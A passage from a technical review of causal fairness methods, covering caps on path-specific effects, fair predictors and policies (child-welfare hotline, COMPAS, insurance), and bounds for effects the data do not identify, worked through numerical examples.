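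The first 0.5 units of allowance raise the value by 2.5, and the next 2.5 units raise it by only 1.5. Linear programs of this kind always have such diminishing returns, because an optimizer uses the allowance first where it adds the most value. Removing the last bit of a forbidden effect therefore sacrifices the most value per unit.

Capping the effect at zero also differs from requiring it to be exactly zero. If a new message made users less likely to think that they cannot cope without the app, its effect through that belief would be negative. A cap of zero would permit the message, but a requirement of exactly zero would not, unless the operator offset it with another message that increased dependence. Exact constraints are also harder to satisfy when learning from data. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) shows that Lagrange multipliers can handle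 them if the model is flexible enough, but the guarantees require stronger assumptions than those for upper limits.

### Effects that cancel

A cap on the average effect can allow large effects on particular people. Suppose the app has only the standard and the guilt message, and two equally large groups of users. Among newcomers, the guilt message raises the chance of the belief from 0.2 to 0.8, as before. Long-time users resent it, and their chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The effects are +3 and −3, so sending the guilt message to everyone satisfies a cap of zero on the average effect.

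It is also the best policy under that cap. The guilt message yields 5 from each newcomer and 2 from each long-time user, for an average of 3.5. The standard message yields 1 and 4, for an average of 2.5. The guilt message yields 2 less from each long-time user than the standard message would. The operator sends it to them only because its negative effect on them offsets its positive effect on newcomers, which keeps the policy within the cap.

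A separate cap of zero for each group prevents this. Newcomers then get the standard message, the operator has no reason to annoy the long-time users, and the average value falls to 2.5. Each group has its own linear program and Lagrange multiplier, and the operator has to estimate each group's effects from less data. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead avoid cancellation by assuming that the treatment raises the risk of the adverse event for every type of patient.

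Even a cap per group averages over the people within the group. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, try to protect each individual. They consider two decisions about the same applicant, one as if the applicant were a woman and one as if the applicant were a man along the forbidden paths only, and limit the probability that the two differ. Data cannot reveal this probability, because nobody observes both versions of an applicant. But it is at most twice what it would be if the two decisions were independent, which is

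2 × [p₁ × (1 − p₀) + p₀ × (1 − p₁)],

where p₀ and p₁ are the acceptance rates for the two versions. Chikahara and colleagues add this upper limit to the training loss as a penalty, and report much fairer individual predictions at a slight cost in accuracy.

However, the limit is crude. It equals 1 when a firm accepts half of its applicants in both versions, even if gender makes no difference to anyone. It reaches zero only if the firm accepts everybody or nobody. The penalty therefore also discourages acceptance rates near one half, for reasons unrelated to fairness.

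Adding up effects over time can also hide violations, because a small effect in one round can offset a large one in another. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies a system that makes a series of decisions and learns from the reward of each action. A person's protected attribute may change the expected reward by at most a tolerance τ. The paper prevents offsetting by summing only the amounts by which the effect exceeds τ.

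Huh and colleagues also prove that such a cap can be impossible to learn. Two environments can produce identical rewards for every action but differ in which actions are fair, because fairness depends on a counterfactual reward that the system never observes. In at least one of them, the sum of lost reward and violations then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If the observed data carry information about every parameter of the reward model, the sum can grow more slowly, at about T^(2/3), and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

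### Building the constraint into a predictor

The constrained likelihood of 2018 is hard to maximize, because the path effect g is usually a complicated function of all the model's parameters. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2022), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, rewrite the model so that the path effect is itself a parameter. Let S be the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1, M a mediator and X background characteristics, and suppose that the direct effect of S is forbidden. The expected outcome then has the form

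E[Y | s, m, x] = f(s, m, x) − Σ f(s, m', x') × p(m' | S = 0, x') × p(x') + w₀ + w × s,

where the sum runs over all values m' and x'. The function f describes how the outcome varies with the mediator and the background characteristics. The sum subtracts the average of f over a population in which the mediator is distributed as it would be for S = 0. Averaging the whole expression over that population therefore leaves only w₀ + w × s. The difference between s = 1 and s = 0 is w, which is the direct effect. An analyst can set w to zero, or keep it between two limits, and fit everything else with ordinary software. The same device works for other sets of forbidden paths that include the direct one.

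In a comparison of several methods on 5,000 simulated cases with a direct effect of 2.19, the mean squared error without a constraint was 1.00. The 2018 method, which kept the effect between −0.05 and 0.05, had an error of 3.50 and left an effect of 0.05. Rewriting the model reduced the error only to 3.38.

A hybrid method helped much more. The 2018 method gives every person in the data the same weight when it averages over background characteristics. The hybrid method lets these weights vary along with the model's parameters, and it fits past and new cases together, so it can use everything known about the new ones. Its error was 1.17, or 1.57 when combined with the rewritten model. But it can satisfy the constraint partly by giving more weight to people whose effects offset those of others. The effect is then close to zero in the reweighted population, but not necessarily among the actual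 applicants.

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, avoid the constrained search altogether for squared-error predictions. They start from the best unconstrained predictor, ψ, and correct it with a formula. The underlying theory comes from Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*. For a person with characteristics z = (s, m, x), the corrected prediction is

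ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ × D(z) / E[D(Z)²].

Θ is the forbidden effect in the unconstrained predictor, and D(z) measures how strongly a change in the prediction for people like z would change that effect. If only the direct effect is forbidden,

D(s, m, x) = [(2s − 1) / P(S = s | x)] × [P(m | S = 0, x) / P(m | S = s, x)].

The first factor is positive for s = 1 and negative for s = 0, and it is large in magnitude for people whose group is rare at their value of x. The second factor gives more weight to people whose mediator value is typical of the group S = 0.

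With these weights, the forbidden effect of any predictor is the average of D(Z) times its prediction. The task is therefore to minimize E[(ψ* − ψ)²] + λ × E[D × ψ*]. Setting the derivative to zero for each z gives ψ* = ψ − (λ/2) × D. Substituting this into the condition E[D × ψ*] = 0 gives λ/2 = Θ / E[D²], which yields the formula.

Suppose a firm scores applicants, 80 per cent of whom are men, and men and women have the same distribution of qualifications. Being a man directly adds 8 points to the predicted score. Then D is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for men and −1/0.2 = −5 for women, and E[D²] = 0.8 × 1.25² + 0.2 × 5² = 6.25. The correction subtracts 8 × 1.25 / 6.25 = 1.6 points from each man's score and adds 8 × 5 / 6.25 = 6.4 points to each woman's. This closes the 8-point gap and leaves the average score unchanged. Each woman's score changes more than each man's because there are fewer women, so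 changing their scores adds less to the total error.

The increase in mean squared error is Θ² / E[D²], or 64 / 6.25 = 10.24 in this example. Giving every man the score of a comparable woman would also remove the effect, but would increase the error by 0.8 × 64 = 51.2. If the firm tolerates a remaining effect of t, then Θ − t replaces Θ in both the correction and the increase in error. Removing half the effect therefore adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it. For yes-or-no outcomes with logarithmic loss, the correction depends on the corrected prediction, so an analyst has to find λ numerically.

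The formula guarantees a zero effect only on average, and it can give some members of a group an advantage and others a disadvantage even when the original effect was the same for everybody. In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, belonging to group S = 1 raises the predicted outcome by 0.75 for everybody. A characteristic x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the share of people in the group rises with x from 12 to 88 per cent. After the correction, belonging to the group raises the prediction by about 0.22 at x = 0, but lowers it by about 0.52 at x = −2 and x = 2.

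*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) rules out such cancellation for continuous attributes such as age. Its method penalizes any slope of a neural network's prediction with respect to the attribute along a forbidden path, to push the slope toward zero at every point. It also penalizes changes in the slopes along permitted paths, because a network can otherwise partly rebuild the forbidden effect from correlated variables. In one simulation, the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, and only the direct effect of X was forbidden. Constraining that effect alone reduced the slopes for Z and W from 1 to about 0.5, because both variables are correlated with X and could stand in for the missing −X.

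Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can remove the direct effect of an attribute and fully preserve the effect of a permitted variable only if the attribute and the variable do not interact. For instance, if experience counts for more at some ages than at others, no predictor can ignore age and still give experience its true effect at every age. Their method lets the analyst choose how much weight to put on each requirement when the two conflict.

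## Learning fair policies from recorded decisions (from 2019)

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi and colleagues extended the "fair world" method from prediction to decision-making. This problem is harder because a new decision rule replaces the recorded decisions and so changes the outcomes that follow from them, whereas a fair predictor changes only the forecast.

### The child-welfare hotline

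Their example is the child-welfare hotline, which receives many thousands of calls a year about child abuse and neglect. For each call, a screener uses a calculated risk level to decide whether to send a caseworker. In the causal graph, S is the family's race, X is background information, A is the decision to visit, and M is the set of features between race and the decision, which might include a record of drug use or imprisonment. Child protective services may later separate the child from the family, or the child may be hospitalized. The utility Y combines these two outcomes.

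A learned rule can be unfair in two ways. Past screeners may have treated families differently because of race, and a rule learned from their records can repeat this. Nabi and colleagues call this retrospective bias. Prospective bias comes from the new rule itself, for example if it uses race inappropriately as an input. Removing race from the inputs does not correct bias in the records, and an optimizer given unbiased records can still use race when that raises utility.

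They therefore constrain two effects. With s' as the reference value of race and s as the other value, these are

- the effect on the decision, E[A(s, M(s'))] − E[A(s')];
- the effect on the outcome, E[Y(s, M(s'))] − E[Y(s')].

M keeps its reference value in both, so race may still influence visits through features that predict abuse. The effect on the outcome covers every other path from race to utility, including the one that runs through the decision. Each decision in a sequence has its own constraint.

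To estimate the effect on the outcome, Nabi and colleagues multiply each recorded Y by the weight D(S, M, X) and average the results. Nabi and Benkeser later used the same weight to correct predictors. The weight is negative for the reference group. In the other group, it is larger for values of M that are more common in the reference group. Using A instead of Y gives the effect on the decision. Suppose that M records only whether the family had been reported before, that there are no background characteristics, and that each group accounts for half of all calls. The table gives invented visit rates, with group 0 as the reference.

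| Group | Earlier reports | Share of calls | Visit rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | No | 0.20 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.6 | −2 |
| 0 | No | 0.35 | 0.2 | −2 |

Multiplying the three numbers in each row and adding the products gives 0.21 + 0.28 − 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.17. Screeners visited 58 per cent of the families in group 1 and 32 per cent of those in group 0, a gap of 26 percentage points. The direct effect of race accounts for 17 of these points, and the other 9 arise because group 1 has more earlier reports.

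The estimators need only models of the attribute, p(S | X), and the mediator, p(M | S, X). Nabi and colleagues fit these two models by maximum likelihood while constraining both estimated effects to be zero or close to it. They leave the rest of the distribution unconstrained for practical reasons. Constraining the model of decisions would limit the rules the optimizer can search, and the model of outcomes describes something the agency does not control, such as how a family responds to a visit.

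Nabi and colleagues later proved in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* that letting more of the distribution change never moves the fair world further from the records and may bring it closer. But the rule can then use the observed values of fewer features.

### Deciding about a new family

As with predictions, new cases come from the real world rather than the fair world p*, so the rule cannot use a new family's observed S and M. It either averages over them or replaces them with random draws from p*.

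In Q-learning, a regression estimates Q(x, s, m, a), the expected utility of action a for a family with the given features. For a single decision, the averaged version is

Q*(x, a) = Σ Q(x, s, m, a) × p*(m | s, x) × p*(s | x),

where the sum runs over all values of s and m. The rule picks the action with the highest Q*. The regression itself must still include S and M, because they influenced both the recorded decisions and the outcomes. Leaving them out would mix the effect of a visit with the reasons for it.

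With several decisions, earlier actions and results carry information about s and m, so the weights must account for this. The paper's general formula also multiplies by the recorded probability of the current action. For a single decision, that would turn Q* back into the confounded association between action and outcome, so the product should stop at the previous action.

Value search instead compares the rules in a limited set. It estimates each rule's value from the cases where the recorded decisions matched the rule, dividing each outcome by the probability of those decisions. The fair version averages this calculation over p*, or replaces each record with several copies that have newly drawn values of S and M. The supplement adapts G-estimation in a similar way.

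Averaging can discard a lot of useful information. Suppose a visit is worth 3 to a family with earlier reports and −1 to any other, and that 40 per cent of families have such reports, both in the records and in the fair world. A rule that uses the reports visits only those families and gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per call. An averaging rule values every visit at 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it visits every family and gains 0.6 per call. If the agency instead draws a value of M for each family and visits if the draw indicates earlier reports, it visits 40 per cent of families at random and gains only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per call.

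The constraint allows these reports to influence visits, but the method still prevents the rule from using them. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information. They left finding a general method that avoids both averaging and resampling as an open problem.

### The guarantee and a counterexample

According to the paper's main theorem, if the models p*(S | X) and p*(M | S, X) make both forbidden effects zero, then both effects remain zero when these models are combined with any decision rule and any outcome mechanism. If this were true, an optimizer could search all rules for the highest utility without violating the constraints.

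The proof writes the effect on the outcome, under the new rule, as

Σ {Ẽ[Y | s, m, x] − Ẽ[Y | s', m, x]} × p*(m | s', x) × p(x),

where the tilde marks averages under the new rule. The next line replaces these averages with the ones in the records, E[Y | s, m, x]. But those depend on how people made the recorded decisions:

E[Y | s, m, x] = Σ p(a | s, m, x) × E[Y | a, s, m, x],

with the sum over actions a. A new rule changes p(a | s, m, x), and so generally changes the average.

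A small counterexample shows that this matters. Let S be 0 or 1 with equal probability, with no mediators or background characteristics. In the records, a fair coin decides whether A is 0 or 1, and utility is

Y = S × (A − 1/2).

People with S = 0 always have an outcome of 0. People with S = 1 have an outcome of 1/2 if A = 1 and −1/2 if A = 0, which averages to 0. The attribute therefore affects neither the decision nor the average outcome. Both constraints already hold, so the fair world is identical to the records.

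The best rule sets A = 1 for everybody and raises average utility from 0 to 1/4. People with S = 1 now get 1/2 and people with S = 0 still get 0, so the effect of S on Y is 1/2, although the theorem implies that it is zero. Averaging out S leads to the same rule, because A = 1 is then worth 1/4 and A = 0 is worth −1/4. The effect of S remains because the two groups respond differently to the same treatment.

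The theorem's claim about decisions also fails for some rules, such as A = S, under which the attribute completely determines the action. Averaging excludes this rule, and if S does not influence X, it removes every effect of the attribute on a single decision. Averaging gives less protection when there is more than one decision, because a second visit may depend on the result of the first, and race may influence that result directly. The method classes this path as forbidden, but removing S and M from the rule's inputs does not block it.

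The theorem holds if decisions in the fair world continue to follow the recorded rule. It also holds for a new rule if neither the old nor the new decisions depend directly on the attribute and, for given m and x, switching from one action to another changes utility by the same amount in both groups. Under these strong conditions, the difference between the groups is the same under both rules. Without such conditions, the theorem establishes fairness in a corrected version of the past, but it does not establish that fairness will hold after the agency adopts the optimal rule.

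For a fixed model of the mediator, the effect under a new rule π is

Σ p(x) × p(m | s', x) × {π(a | s, m, x) × E[Y | a, s, m, x] − π(a | s', m, x) × E[Y | a, s', m, x]},

summed over x, m and a. This is linear in the rule's probabilities, so an analyst can add it as a cap to the linear program for capped effects. In the counterexample, a rule that chooses A = 1 with probability q for everybody has an effect of q − 1/2. A cap of exactly zero then leads back to the coin toss, with a value of 0 instead of 1/4.

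The theorem's premise can also be impossible to satisfy. The direct effect of race on the recorded visits does not depend on p(S | X), and a new model of M changes only the weight on each value of M. In the hotline table, the difference between the groups is 0.1 among families with earlier reports and 0.2 among the others, so no model of M can bring the direct effect below 0.1. The estimate can still reach zero, because the estimator applies weights from the altered models to the actual records. If the model of S puts group 1 at 60.5 per cent of calls instead of the true 50 per cent, the estimate falls from 0.17 to zero without any change in how screeners treat anyone.

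This is less serious for decisions, since the new rule replaces the screeners' decisions. But the same argument applies to outcomes, and the method doesn't change the mechanism that produces them. The official record of the paper by Nabi and colleagues lists no correction or reply, and none seems to have been published elsewhere.

### Simulated cases and criminal defendants

Nabi and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 simulated cases with two decisions each. Before any constraint, the forbidden effect on the outcome was 1.918, and they required it to be between −0.1 and 0.1. The effects on the two decisions, measured as odds ratios, were 0.718 and 0.921, and they required both to be between 0.95 and 1.05. The "fair" policies in the table use averaging. The single-decision results come from a separate simulation.

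| Method | Recorded decisions | Unconstrained policy | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, two decisions | 4.82 | 7.22 | 6.10 |
| Value search, two decisions | 4.82 | 7.62 | 6.27 |
| Q-learning, one decision | 0.24 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Value search, one decision | 0.24 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| G-estimation, one decision | 0.24 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

The fair policies keep between 81 and 94 per cent of the improvement over the recorded decisions with one decision, and slightly more than half with two. The value-search figures for two decisions are less certain than the others. The margin for the unconstrained policy is 0.265, compared with 0.005 for Q-learning. Value search covered only a limited set of rules, so its higher estimate probably reflects noise or errors in the models rather than a better policy.

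The experimental results show how much utility the method gives up. They do not include the forbidden effects under the learned policies, so they do not show whether those policies are fair in the intended sense.

The second application uses COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used in deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. The data cover 5,278 African-American and Caucasian defendants. They contain no suitable decision or utility, so Nabi and colleagues constructed both. They treated the 28.9 per cent of defendants with scores of 7 or more (out of 10) as detained, and defined

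Y = (1 − A) × [−θ × R + (1 − R)] − A,

where A = 1 means detention and R = 1 means that the person reoffended within two years. Detention thus has a utility of −1, and releasing someone has a utility of 1 if the person does not reoffend and −θ otherwise. If r is the probability of reoffending, release is better when r is below 2/(1 + θ). An optimizer therefore detains nobody when θ is below 1. It detains people with a risk above two thirds when θ is 2, and above one half when θ is 3.

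The fair policy blocked the direct effect of race on detention and the corresponding effect on utility, but allowed effects of race through prior convictions. For most values of θ, it narrowed but did not close the racial gap in detention rates compared with the unconstrained policy. Between θ = 2 and θ = 3, the two policies differed, and both detained fewer people than the recorded scores would. Above 3, both detained more. The utility loss from the constraint was almost zero over a range of θ values but large around θ = 3.

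Nabi and colleagues suggest that also constraining the effect through prior convictions would narrow the gap further. However, a rule that averages out race and convictions, as in their simulations, can depend only on age and gender. If they used averaging here too, the remaining gap must come from age and gender differences between the groups, which a constraint on convictions would not directly address. The choice of θ matters at least as much as the constraint, since it determines whether the "optimal" policy detains nobody or detains more people than before.

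### Equal treatment by transforming the features

Some recent methods for fair policy learning require decisions to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, rather than constraining path-specific effects. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason: independence can be checked directly in the data, whereas causal definitions of fairness require a model of how the attribute influences every feature that the decision rule uses.

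Their method transforms the features before learning. It replaces a feature A with

Ã = F⁻¹(F(A | S)),

where F(A | S) is the person's percentile within their own group and F⁻¹ converts a percentile into a value for the whole population. A woman whose earnings are at the 60th percentile among women thus gets the earnings at the 60th percentile among everybody. The transformed feature has the same distribution in each group, so a rule based on it alone treats the groups equally on average.

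This guarantee fails with several features because the method adjusts each feature separately. Suppose half of each group scores above the median on each of two tests. In the first group, the same people score above the median on both tests, while in the second group nobody does. A rule that requires scores above the median on both tests then selects half of the first group and nobody from the second.

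The rule is a short decision tree. Bearth and colleagues convert its thresholds back to the original units to make it easier to understand, which gives each group its own thresholds. For example, a tree might offer a course to people below the 40th percentile of earnings in their group, which could mean 50,000 francs for men and 35,000 for women. If a man and a woman both earned 40,000, only the man would be offered the course, because of their sex. The rule creates this direct effect to offset the effect through earnings, whereas the hotline constraints prohibit direct effects of the attribute and permit effects through suitable mediators.

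In an application to Swiss programs for unemployed people, the fairness adjustment reduced average employment chances only slightly. Some types of people gained and others lost. The changes occurred mainly among people with weak ties to the labor market.

In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) train a neural network to choose among several treatments independently of a sensitive attribute. A second network is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's internal representation, and the first network is penalized when those predictions are accurate. Another penalty discourages correlation between the attribute and the first network's outputs. If training reached its theoretical optimum, neither the representation nor the decisions would contain any information about the attribute.

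They tested FairITR on a stroke trial with 19,435 patients and four combinations of aspirin and heparin. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient's country was among the 30 richest. They measured disparity as half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares for each treatment, which ranges from 0 to 1. A similar method without a fairness adjustment had a disparity of 0.224 when it used the attribute and 0.076 when it did not. FairITR had a disparity of 0.037. It also had a slightly higher estimated share of patients with a good outcome, at 38.4 per cent compared with 37.6 and 37.3 per cent respectively.

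In an email marketing trial with 64,000 customers, leaving out the attribute reduced the disparity only from 0.498 to 0.478. FairITR reduced it to 0.048 with almost no loss in the estimated rate of visits to the website. But that rate was between 18.3 and 18.4 per cent for every method, so the choice of email made little difference to begin with, and a fairness constraint could not have lowered the rate much.

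*Counterfactual fairness*, a causal alternative, requires that a person would have had the same chance of each action if they had belonged to another group. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply this to a program that chose between automated and live counseling calls for patients at risk of opioid misuse. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, so an algorithm that relies on reported pain might give them too few live calls. The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of each group and bases the decision on all of these reports together, so the patient's actual group makes no difference.

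Wang and colleagues assume that individual variation adds to a group's average. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that each feature increases with a single hidden factor. This allows matching people by percentile, much as Bearth and colleagues do.

In data on 207 patients, 46 per cent of decisions would have changed with a patient's ethnicity when the learner used ethnicity as an input. The figure was 17 per cent without that input and 10 per cent with the new method. For sex, leaving out the attribute worked slightly better than the new method (6 per cent compared with 9). These figures rely on counterfactual reports estimated by the same procedure. The data also provide little evidence about any loss of value from making decisions fairer, because even random decisions had an estimated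 value close to that of the learned policies.

Counterfactual fairness removes both the direct and the indirect influence of the attribute on decisions, so a policy maker cannot use it to permit an effect through one mediator while prohibiting one through another. None of these feature transformations controls what happens after the decision. In the counterexample, they would all allow A = 1 for everybody, and the outcomes would still differ by 1/2.

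### Fair actions and fair outcomes together

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, address this gap by measuring how fair outcomes are under the new rule. For example, a training program might admit men and women equally, but caring duties or a lack of transport might prevent more women from finishing it. In one version of their method, people with the same characteristics x must have the same probability of each action and the same expected outcome, regardless of the sensitive attribute.

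With two possible actions, both conditions can hold only if neither group does better under both actions. Let g₁ be the difference in expected outcomes between the groups under action 1, and g₀ the difference under action 0. If everyone with characteristics x gets action 1 with probability q, the outcomes are equal when

q × g₁ + (1 − q) × g₀ = 0.

A solution between 0 and 1 exists only if g₁ and g₀ have opposite signs or at least one is zero, and it is unique unless both are zero. In the counterexample, g₁ = 1/2 and g₀ = −1/2, so q = 1/2, and the coin toss is again the only rule that satisfies both conditions.

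Equal outcomes are easier to achieve if the rule may treat the groups differently. Each group can then reach any average between its outcomes under the two actions, so a solution exists whenever the groups' ranges overlap. Suppose women can reach averages from 2 to 5 and men from 4 to 8. A rule can then give both groups the same average, anywhere from 4 to 5. If the same action is best for both groups, the rule must choose it with different probabilities for women and men, because men do better than women under each action.

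When no rule satisfies both conditions, Bian and colleagues look for rules for which any change that reduces one kind of unfairness increases the other. Among these, they choose the one with the highest value. Fairness takes priority over utility, so if a rule satisfies both conditions, the method selects it however much utility it sacrifices.

They applied the method to 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, using simulated premiums. The action was to classify a customer as high-risk or low-risk, the sensitive attribute was gender, and the measures of unfairness were average squared differences.

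| Policy | Value to the insurer | Unfairness of actions | Unfairness of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Fair actions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Making the actions completely fair left about a third of the unfairness in outcomes. The combined method removed most of the unfairness in both actions and outcomes, and the insurer's result was about 8 per cent worse than without constraints. In a second application, to 335 applicants for an entrepreneurship program, the best policy without constraints was to admit everyone, which is fair but unrealistic. With a limit of 179 places, the combined method reduced unfairness in actions from 0.68 to 0.09 and in outcomes from 0.12 to 0.06. The estimated share of applicants who went on to work in startups fell from 23 to 22 per cent.

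Bian and colleagues' condition that compares people with the same x comes close to a constraint on a path effect, although they do not define their conditions that way. Suppose x contains all the background characteristics and permitted mediators, and there are no hidden common causes. Then equal expected outcomes at every x imply that the forbidden effect in the hotline example is zero under the new rule. This condition is stricter than a limit on the average effect, since differences at one value of x cannot offset those at another. But it permits every path through x, including any through a feature that the policy maker considers a proxy for race or sex.

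## Constraints on effects that the data only bound (from 2019)

To apply a cap on a forbidden effect, a policy maker has to compare the effect's size with the cap. Often the data do not determine that size but narrow it to an interval. The ends of the interval are the effect's *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the causal assumptions. The policy maker then has to decide when an interval respects the cap.

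### Why an effect may not be identified

Suppose that in the coaching app, the belief M raises the operator's utility Y both directly and by leading users to open the app every day (Z). The graph is A → M → Z → Y, plus an arrow from M to Y. To limit only the effect through daily use, the operator must consider what would happen if Z depended on the belief a user would have after the guilt message, while Y depended directly on the belief the same user would have after the standard message. The effect can therefore depend on how many users would form the belief after both messages, which no experiment reveals because each user gets only one. If 20 per cent form the belief after the standard message and 80 per cent after the guilt message, between 0 and 20 per cent could be users who would form it after both.

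Researchers call this graph a *kite*. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the result to a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. The result holds even without hidden common causes. The operator can avoid the problem by restricting everything that passes through the belief, rather than only one of the two routes out of it.

Hidden common causes, such as anxiety that affects both a user's belief and her spending, are a more frequent obstacle. Questions about particular people can also be unanswerable even when the population average is known. An example is what would otherwise have happened to an applicant whose actual result is on record.

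Selection into the data is easier to overlook. Methods for the path effects of a sensitive attribute usually assume that nothing links the attribute to the hidden causes of the other variables. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that this treats the attribute as if it were randomly assigned, like a drug in a trial. The assumption requires that the men in the data, had they been born female, would on average look like the women. This may be roughly true of a whole country, but it is less plausible for law school applicants, because some of the men might never have taken the admissions test if they had been born female. Sex can therefore be related to ambition among applicants even if it is unrelated to ambition in the population.

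The paper derives a test from this. In the Adult data set, the census income records that Nabi and Shpitser used in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, women were 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. If selection were harmless, a woman with given characteristics would be 0.475 times as likely to be included as she would have been as a man, so her probability of inclusion could not exceed 0.475. But the data set includes everyone in the census source who met fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year, so women who met them had a probability of 1, which is above that limit.

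Fawkes and colleagues conclude that Nabi and Shpitser's experiment on these data, and a similar one by Silvia Chiappa, did not meet the conditions that guarantee identification. The estimates could still be close to the truth, but the theory does not ensure it. The test does not cover race, because Fawkes and colleagues consider the underlying assumption implausible for race even in a whole population. A child's race is correlated with the family's education, income and neighborhood, but did not cause them.

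### A cautious and a lenient rule

Suppose the app's operator has measured the total value of each message in an experiment but doesn't know how much of it comes through the belief. The data show only that the effect through the belief is between 0.2 and 1.4 for the exercise plan and between 2 and 4 for the guilt message. The true effects are still 0.5 and 3, and the cap is 1.

A cautious operator requires the upper bound to meet the cap. If p is the probability of sending the plan and q that of sending the guilt message, the constraint is

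1.4p + 4q ≤ 1.

The plan is worth 2.5 more than the standard message, or about 1.8 more per unit of worst-case effect. The guilt message is worth 4 more, or 1 more per unit. The operator therefore uses the whole allowance on the plan, sending it with probability 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent.

A lenient operator requires only the lower bound to meet the cap, so the constraint is 0.2p + 2q ≤ 1. The operator can then send the guilt message up to 44 per cent of the time and the plan otherwise. The lenient rule permits any policy that might meet the cap, whereas the cautious rule permits only policies that are certain to meet it.

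The operator can also replace the cap with a penalty that depends on how sensitive each effect is to the missing information, for example by subtracting the effect's upper bound from the action's value. The scores are then 1 for the standard message, 3.5 − 1.4 = 2.1 for the plan and 5 − 4 = 1 for the guilt message.

| Rule | Policy | Value | True effect | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
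| Cap with known effects | Guilt message 20%, plan 80% | 3.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cautious | Plan 71%, standard message 29% | 2.79 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Lenient | Guilt message 44%, plan 56% | 4.17 | 1.61 | 2.56 |
| Penalty on the upper bound | Plan always | 3.50 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

The lenient rule earns more than the best policy with known effects because it breaks the cap. It also becomes looser as the operator knows less about the guilt message's effect. If the operator knew only that this effect was not negative, the lower bound would be zero, and the lenient rule would send the message to everyone.

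The cautious rule instead gives the operator a reason to investigate, because a study that lowered the plan's upper bound from 1.4 to 1 would raise the value from 2.79 to 3.5. More research on the guilt message alone would not raise the value. The message's true effect is 3, so no valid upper bound can be lower than that. Even with a bound of 3, the message would add only 1.3 per unit of worst-case effect, which is less than the plan adds.

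These calculations treat the two intervals separately. If no single causal model allows both effects to reach their upper bounds, the worst case for a mixture of the two messages is lower than the weighted average of those bounds. Computing the bound for the whole policy may then allow an operator to permit more.

When the constraint caps the action's effects, the cautious rule always has a solution, because the operator can send everyone the standard message. This message is the reference action, and its effect is the difference between Y(a') and Y(a', M(a')). These are the same outcome, so the effect is zero in every causal model.

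There is no such guarantee for a sensitive attribute. Treating everyone alike removes its effect on the decision in every causal model, but its effect on the outcome can remain. Suppose the forbidden effect of race on the outcome is between 0.1 and 0.3 if caseworkers visit every family, and between 0.1 and 0.4 if they visit none. Visiting every family, no families, or families chosen by lottery then leaves an effect of at least 0.1, which exceeds a cap of 0.05 even by the lenient standard. Treating the groups differently might offset the effect, but would usually violate the constraint on decisions.

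### Searching all compatible causal models

The cautious rule has to give up less when the interval is narrower. Wu and colleagues compute the narrowest valid interval by searching over all causal models that fit the graph and the data. The search is possible because, when each variable takes only a few values, hidden factors matter only through the responses they produce.

In the kite example, users fall into four types: those who would form the belief whichever message they received, only after the guilt message, only after the standard message, or after neither. Hidden influences on the belief act by determining a user's type. If hidden causes link several variables, the unknowns are the shares of users with each combination of types. Both the distribution of the data and the path effect are linear in these shares, so one linear program finds the smallest effect consistent with the data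 and another finds the largest. The two are equal if the data identify the effect.

Suppose that users with the belief buy a subscription without advertisements, so daily use earns the operator 5 in advertising only from users without the belief. Of the users with the belief, 90 per cent open the app every day, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Let j be the share of users who would form the belief after both messages. Then a share 0.8 − j would form it only after the guilt message, and a share j after neither. If subscriptions stay as they would be after the standard message and daily use responds to the guilt message, the advertising revenue is

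5 × [0.9 × (0.8 − j) + 0.1 × j] = 3.6 − 4j.

After the standard message, it is 5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the effect through daily use is 3.2 − 4j. Since j can be anything from 0 to 0.2, the bounds are 2.4 and 3.2.

The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued variable has 4 types if it has one two-valued cause, 16 if it has two and 256 if it has three. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables that prevent identification need types, which makes the programs much smaller.

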